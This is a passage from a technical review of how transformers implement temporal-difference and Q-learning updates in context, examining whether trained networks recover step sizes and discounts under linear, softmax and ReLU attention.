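where one can read $c$ from the reward entry or from $K_-$. A heat map of $K_+$ alone may therefore show no pattern at all, even when the network applies the discount perfectly.

The convergence theorem is again local and covers only these six blocks, but it applies to gradient descent with finite steps. It assumes the tasks vary enough that any change in the combinations alters the update for some prompts. For the random tasks in the experiments, at low temperatures, the worst-case number of steps needed to reduce the error by a given factor grows like $\tau^{-5}$, so halving the temperature multiplies that number by 32.

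The experiments measure the absolute size of both settings, which the cosines do not. The researchers trained the six blocks on 20.48 million random tasks with a discount of 0.5 and a step size of 0.2, using five random seeds for each temperature. They estimated $c$ for each network and calculated how far the combinations were from their targets. The third column below combines the relative errors in all second-layer relations, including those for the step size and the discount. The last column gives the error in the update.

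| Temperature | First-layer scale (target) | Second-layer relations | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 (1) | 0.0054% | 0.0028% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 (2) | 0.0049% | 0.0028% |
| 0.2 | 4.992 (5) | 0.0064% | 0.0039% |
| 0.1 | 8.174 (10) | 0.066% | 0.076% |

Given these errors, at a temperature of 0.2, the effective step size is within about 0.00002 of 0.2 and the effective discount is within about 0.00005 of 0.5. One of the networks had $c = 0.968$, so estimating the step size from its second-layer value block alone would give about 0.207.

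This experiment is also relevant to the open question of why value training made the two blocks of the score matrix nearly equal. Equal blocks would have given a discount of 1 here (with $L = I$), but training produced 0.5. So gradient training can adjust the ratio between the blocks when the target requires it, at least when the target is an update.

The last row of the table shows that even imitation doesn't recover every setting equally well. At a temperature of 0.1, the first layer's scale was 18% too low, but the update was wrong by less than 0.1%. At low temperatures, the best action gets almost all the weight in the average, so changing the temperature hardly affects the output.

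A larger version of the experiment shows the same effect during training. It had 16 trainable blocks, again with five seeds and a temperature of 0.2. After 25.6 million tasks, the update error was 0.06%, but the first-layer scale was 4.61 instead of 5. The training learning rate was then raised and lowered again in stages. By 46.4 million tasks, the scale had reached 4.951 and the update error had fallen to 0.0126%. If only the effective step size were wrong, it would be off by at most 0.0126%. The temperature, by contrast, depended noticeably on the training schedule.

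### Stored or chosen?

These networks may have recovered the numbers only because the teacher supplied them. Liang and Lai's construction works for every positive step size, including those at which repeated updates diverge. Training a network to imitate a teacher with one of those divergent step sizes would reward it for copying the bad value exactly. Successful imitation therefore shows that training can store a number in the weights, but not that the number is useful.

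The Q-learning results suggest that the teacher's step size was a poor choice for the test. The researchers gave each agent 20,000 interactions with each of 512 new tasks. With 20 transitions per prompt, the six-block network at a temperature of 0.2 earned an average return of 0.488, close to its teacher's 0.486. When they cut the prompts to five transitions, the same network could make four times as many updates from the same number of interactions, and its return rose to 0.519. Ordinary Q-learning with a step size that shrinks as the agent revisits a state-action pair reached 0.532, against 0.537 for the optimal policy. More progress per interaction clearly helped, so a larger step size would probably have helped too, but the imitation loss did not reward the network for learning one.

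Regression provides an example of a step size that does come from the task. In *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025), a one-layer transformer receives $n$ examples with $d$-dimensional inputs and has to output the true weight vector of the linear model. No teacher's update enters the target. The network with the lowest loss performs one gradient step from zero, with the step size

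$$\eta^* = \frac{n}{n+d+1}$$

For 20 examples in ten dimensions this is about 0.65. For independent standard normal inputs, a step of size $\eta$ leaves an expected squared error proportional to

$$1 - 2\eta + \eta^2\left(1 + \frac{d+1}{n}\right)$$

The fraction comes from sampling noise, and setting the derivative to zero gives $\eta^*$. More examples reduce the noise, so the best step size moves towards 1. No comparable formula is available for a TD network trained on values.

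A network trained to imitate the teacher's update doesn't always recover the teacher's step size. Liang and Lai also trained an actor-critic network on prompts that contained the raw features of the chosen action in place of $g_j$. The network could not reproduce the policy update, because calculating $g_j$ also requires the features of the actions not taken. It still learned the critic's update exactly, but its weights for the policy update were much smaller than the teacher's. Its return levelled off at about 0.31, against the teacher's 0.39, and 15,000 training tasks did not close the gap. Noise probably explains the smaller weights, as it does in regression. The raw features equal $g_j$ plus a part that is irrelevant to the target. A smaller step reduces the error from that part, so copying the teacher's step size no longer minimizes the loss.

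The objection therefore limits what we can conclude from imitation about where a step size comes from, but the experiments are still a useful control. They show that gradient training can set a step size to within about 0.01% when the target depends on it strongly enough. If value training doesn't determine the step size precisely, the reason is not that linear attention can't represent it. The comparison is imperfect because the imitation experiments started all irrelevant weights at zero and the most precise one trained only six blocks, whereas Wang and colleagues left every entry free.

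Imitation could also provide the different starting weights for the value-training test suggested earlier. One could first train networks to imitate TD with step sizes of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, for example, then train them on value predictions alone and see whether their step sizes move closer together.

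## Do the findings hold for softmax attention and other designs?

Nearly all the networks discussed so far used linear attention, but most transformers in practical use apply softmax to their attention scores. Softmax changes how a layer can carry out TD and where the step size and discount can be located.

### What softmax takes away

Softmax weights are positive and add up to 1, but the linear construction needs scores of both signs. In the two-state chain from the earlier sections, the column for A→B has a score of −1 with itself and 0.9 with the other column. Softmax cannot produce two weights with opposite signs, and the corner entry of $P$ can only reverse both signs together.

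In *Beyond Linear Attention*, Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by moving the signs out of the scores. Their value matrix computes the TD errors, and the softmax weights only determine how much each error counts towards each state's estimate.

### Weighted softmax TD

They call the resulting algorithm weighted softmax TD. It updates the value estimates directly, without a weight vector $w$:

$$v_{l+1}(S_i) = v_l(S_i) + \alpha\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\omega_{ji}\left(R_{j+1} + \gamma v_l(S_{j+1}) - v_l(S_j)\right), \qquad \omega_{ji} = \frac{\exp(\phi_j^\top\phi_i)}{\sum_{m=0}^{n-1}\exp(\phi_m^\top\phi_i)}$$

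The estimate for a state therefore moves by a weighted average of all the TD errors in the context, and transitions from states with similar features get the most weight.

The prompt has one column per visited state, which contains the state's features, the reward that follows, and two memory entries that start at zero. After $l$ layers, the lower memory entry is $v_l(S_i)$ and the upper one is $\gamma v_l(S_{i+1})$. The bottom row of the value matrix computes the TD error by adding the reward and the upper memory entry and subtracting the lower one.

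Two attention heads with identical weights update the memory. One adds the weighted TD errors to the lower entries. The other computes the same sums, shifts them one column left, multiplies them by $\gamma$ and adds them to the upper entries. Because both heads compute the same sums, Xie and colleagues also give an equivalent version with one head, followed by a fixed shift borrowed from video-recognition networks.

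The shift makes column order matter. The linear construction works with transitions in any order, but here each column takes its successor from the column to its right, so the query must be the state that follows the last transition.

In the two-state chain with one-hot features, softmax attention gives a weight of 0.73 to a state's own transitions and 0.27 to the other state's. With a step size of 1, the first layer estimates the values of A and B as (0.27, 0.73), compared with (0, 0.5) under linear attention. The estimate for A rises even though leaving A earns no reward, because A's update includes part of B's TD error. After 15 layers the estimates are (3.71, 4.23), still approaching the correct values of (4.74, 5.26).

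### Three entries in one row

The scale of the value matrix alone sets the step size here (1 in the published weights), and the discount is a constant in the shift.

Neither training nor the prompt can change this constant, but training can still change the effective discount. In their proof about pretraining, Xie and colleagues allow any three numbers in place of 1, 1 and −1. Calling them $b$, $k$ and $-c$, the bracket in the update becomes

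$$b R_{j+1} + k\gamma v_l(S_{j+1}) - c\,v_l(S_j)$$

The effective step size is $c$, the effective discount is $\gamma k/c$, and the network multiplies every reward by $b/c$. These are the same ratios as in the network that imitates SARSA, but they are in the value matrix instead of the score matrix. A trained network could therefore have a shift constant of 0.9 and still evaluate policies at a discount of 0.8 or 1.

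### How sharp must the attention be?

Adding up the weights by state makes the update easier to analyse. Let $\Omega_{ss'}$ be the total weight that state $s$ gives to transitions from state $s'$, let $\hat T$ contain the observed transition frequencies, and let $r$ contain the rewards. With $\alpha = 1$, a layer computes

$$v \leftarrow v + \Omega\,(r + \gamma\hat T v - v)$$

This is preconditioned TD with $\Omega$ in place of $C$. The preconditioner now depends on both the prompt's features and the weights, so a network with fixed weights has a different preconditioner for each task. Each row of $\Omega$ sums to 1, so a change that is equal in all states has a step size of 1. In the two-state chain, the difference between the estimates has a step size of 0.46.

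If the attention is perfectly sharp, $\Omega$ is the identity and each layer replaces $v$ with $r + \gamma\hat T v$. Wang, Chandra and Zhang used this update in their convergence proof. It doesn't depend on how often each state occurs, whereas linear attention with the factor $1/n$ learns the values of rarely visited states more slowly.

To guarantee convergence, Xie and colleagues require every state to give its own transitions a weight of more than

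$$\frac{1+\gamma}{2}$$

by some fixed margin, when the states occur with their long-run frequencies. The bound comes from the matrix that multiplies $v$ in each layer, $I - \Omega + \gamma\Omega\hat T$. The absolute values in row $s$ add up to at most $2(1-\Omega_{ss}) + \gamma$, and this is below 1 exactly when $\Omega_{ss}$ exceeds the bound. Every layer then reduces the largest error, apart from sampling noise that shrinks as the context grows.

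The required weight is 0.75 at a discount of 0.5, 0.95 at 0.9 and 0.995 at 0.99. A higher discount therefore requires features that distinguish the states more clearly. For $m$ equally frequent states whose features are perpendicular and have length $s$, the condition becomes

$$s^2 > \ln\frac{(m-1)(1+\gamma)}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, the features must have length at least 1.72 for two states and 2.27 for ten states. Multiplying the feature block of the score matrix by a positive number has the same effect as lengthening the features, so training can sharpen the attention without longer features.

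For some features, no amount of sharpening helps. Suppose two equally frequent states have the scalar features 0.5 and 1. The first state's score is 0.25 with itself but 0.5 with the other state, so the softmax always gives the other state more weight, and scaling up the scores widens the gap. The same can happen whenever a short feature vector points in a similar direction to a longer one.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With one-hot features, the estimates for the two-state chain converge even though the self-weight is 0.73, well below 0.95. Each layer multiplies the error in their sum by 0.9 and the error in their difference by 0.12, so both errors shrink. On this chain, any self-weight above one half is enough for convergence.

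When the iteration converges and no two states have identical features, its limit is the exact value function for the observed transition frequencies. This is because distinct features make $\Omega$ invertible, so the estimates can stop changing only when $v = r + \gamma\hat T v$. The iteration therefore also has an advantage over linear TD, which can only produce weighted sums of the features.

### Are these weights optimal?

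Xie and colleagues proved that, under the same condition, the published weights minimise the pretraining loss from the earlier theorem, which is the norm of the expected update. The condition must hold for all training tasks with a common margin. All layers share their weights, and only $b$, $k$, $c$ and the feature block of the score matrix can vary. The loss goes to zero as the context length, and then the depth, grows without limit.

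The term that grows exponentially with depth, mentioned earlier, is proportional to $L(2+\gamma)^{2L}/n$. At a discount of 0.9, the numerator is about $10^{15}$ for the 15-layer network that the researchers built by hand, so the theorem is of no practical use for that network.

As with linear attention, the theorem does not show that a step size of 1 is better than others. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the row sums are at most $1 - \alpha(2\Omega_{ss} - 1 - \gamma)$, which is still below 1, and the limit is the same. The rest of the proof also holds, so all these step sizes minimise the loss in the same sense, as does every feature block that makes the attention sharp enough. A wrong ratio $k/c$ still prevents the loss from being minimised in this sense, as in linear attention.

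### What training found

Xie and colleagues also trained networks with three shared layers on random versions of Boyan's chain, using multi-task TD. The states had four features, the context length was 10 and the discount was 0.9. They chose the rewards so that a weighted sum of the features exactly matched the true values. They trained on 3,000 tasks, with five random seeds.

They left 30 of the 98 entries in the two matrices free to change. Seven of the 30 cannot affect the output, because the shift overwrites the row they write to. The network therefore could not alter the features or rewards, and its attention weights could depend only on the features. Wang and colleagues imposed no such restrictions in their linear experiments.

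To measure the match with weighted softmax TD, Xie and colleagues defined an emergence score between 0 and 1 for each matrix:

- The score for the value matrix is zero unless the three entries have the signs +, + and −. If they do, it is 1 minus the average deviation of their sizes from the mean size, relative to that mean.
- The score for the score matrix is the share of the feature block's weight that lies on the diagonal (after they normalise each column), multiplied by a similar measure of how equal the diagonal entries are.

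The three entries had the signs +, + and −, with sizes close to those in the construction, and the feature block became sharply diagonal. However, the researchers plotted the weights from the point in training where the lower of the two scores was highest. The heat maps therefore show the weights when they were closest to the construction, which may not be at the end of training.

Neither score depends on the overall size of its matrix, so the score for the value matrix contains no information about the step size. It isn't very sensitive to the discount either. With $b = c$, a score of 0.95 is compatible with any effective discount from 0.80 to just over 1. The heat maps also don't show the step size, because the researchers again divided each matrix by its largest entry. With softmax, the raw value matrix would have been enough to recover the step size.

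The experiments also tracked kernel diagonality, the average weight that a column gives to itself. The score matrix scored high over a wide range of diagonality, while the value matrix's score began to rise only after diagonality reached an intermediate level. Xie and colleagues infer that learning the TD signs requires sufficiently sharp attention.

This has a plausible mechanism. If the attention were completely flat, every state would receive the same average TD error, so all states would have the same estimate $v$. The layer would then compute only $bR + (k\gamma - c)v$. This output depends on the difference $k\gamma - c$ but not on $k$ and $c$ separately, so the predictions would not determine the step size or the discount. The two entries have separate effects only when the attention distinguishes between states.

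The evidence for a causal link is limited, because diagonality and the match with TD could both simply increase with training time. In another experiment, the researchers forced each column to put part of its weight on itself, raising that part from 0.68 to 0.80 during training. They did this to speed up training, which fits the idea that sharp attention helps. The TD pattern also appeared in this experiment when they let the attention scores depend on rewards and value estimates.

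Wang and colleagues had tried softmax earlier, in an appendix to their paper. They trained three-layer networks and compared only their behaviour with that of linear batch TD, because they had no softmax construction to compare the weights with. As the section on training explained, such similarity measures are weak evidence about the step size and the discount. Linear TD is also an imperfect reference, because weighted softmax TD can take a different path and, with coarse features, reach a different limit. The later paper is therefore better evidence about the algorithm, although its network was far more constrained.

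### ReLU and softmax in imitation training

In Liang and Lai's SARSA network, the score of each transition is its TD error, so the signs stay in the scores. They repeated the imitation experiment after applying softmax or ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) to the scores. The table shows the average return on 100 new tasks.

| Attention | Heads | 100 training tasks | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
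| Linear | 1 | 0.290 | 0.370 | 0.404 |
| ReLU | 1 | 0.112 | 0.210 | 0.219 |
| ReLU | 2 | 0.055 | 0.273 | 0.402 |
| Softmax | 1 | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.110 |
| Softmax | 2 | 0.104 | 0.139 | 0.136 |

The teacher's return was 0.403. Two ReLU heads matched it because they can reproduce linear attention exactly:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x$$

One head handles the positive TD errors and the other handles the negative ones. A single ReLU head with the TD weights would ignore every negative error. For example, if a state's target is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, its estimate would rise to 1 instead of settling at 0.5.

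A two-head ReLU network can have different step sizes for positive and negative errors. If the positive one is twice as large, the estimate in this example settles at 0.67. Unequal step sizes are a more serious problem than an unusual step size in linear attention, because they change the value at which the estimate settles. Imitation training penalises this inequality, but the returns do not show whether the two step sizes ended up equal.

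A single softmax head fails because it gives every transition the same positive weight when all TD errors are zero, so the network keeps changing $w$ when the update should be zero. Two softmax heads with opposite signs would cancel in this case. For small scores, the difference between their weights on a transition is roughly proportional to its TD error minus the average error, so most of any error common to all transitions is lost.

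Liang and Lai attribute the softmax results to what the architecture can represent, and say that approximating the update requires more heads. Representation may not fully explain the result for two heads. Two heads with small, opposite scores for the other columns and very large value matrices could approximate linear attention as closely as desired if the last column, which adds nothing to the update, had a large constant score with itself. The last column would then take almost all the weight, and the remaining weights would be nearly proportional to the exponentials of their scores. Training from small initial weights might never find this solution, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the obstacle is representation or training.

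Softmax is useful where the algorithm requires an average, as in the first layer of the Q-learning network in *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control*. A mask restricts each transition to its own candidate actions. If two actions' values differ by 0.5 and the temperature is 0.2, the softmax average is only 0.04 below the higher value. This gap shrinks exponentially toward zero as the temperature falls.

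### One update per generated token

In the chain-of-thought network described earlier, Xie and colleagues keep linear attention and append each new weight vector to the prompt as a token. The value matrix contains the step size $\alpha$ as a block $\alpha I$, and the discount multiplies the successor features in the prompt.

These blocks are the same as in Liang and Lai's SARSA network, so the same formulas give the effective step size and discount. The theorem about optimal weights removes the rescaling ambiguity by fixing the reward entry of the score matrix at 1, but this entry was free to change in the experiments.

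Unlike Liang and Lai, Xie and colleagues trained the network on value predictions by multi-task TD, so no target contained a teacher's step size. They used up to 5,000 random versions of Boyan's chain, with three features and contexts of 30 transitions, and the network generated 16 tokens before each weight update. They trained all 200 entries of the two matrices.

Averaged over ten seeds, the trained matrices had a clear TD pattern, and only the blocks from the construction grew during training. Some seeds ended with both matrices negated, as in the layered networks. The TD pattern can therefore emerge from value training in two different prompt formats. But the researchers again divided each matrix by its largest entry, so the step size can't be determined from the published plots.

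Their stopping rule does not determine the step size either. Every ten tasks, they compared the network's predictions with the solution that batch TD converges to, and they stopped training once the mean squared error stayed below 0.001 for 30 checks in a row. In the one-state task from the earlier sections, any step size from about 3 to 17 would pass this test after 16 updates.

The step size and discount would be easy to measure in this format, because the prompt includes the starting weights and every intermediate estimate appears as a token. The three short prompts for the SARSA network would work here unchanged.
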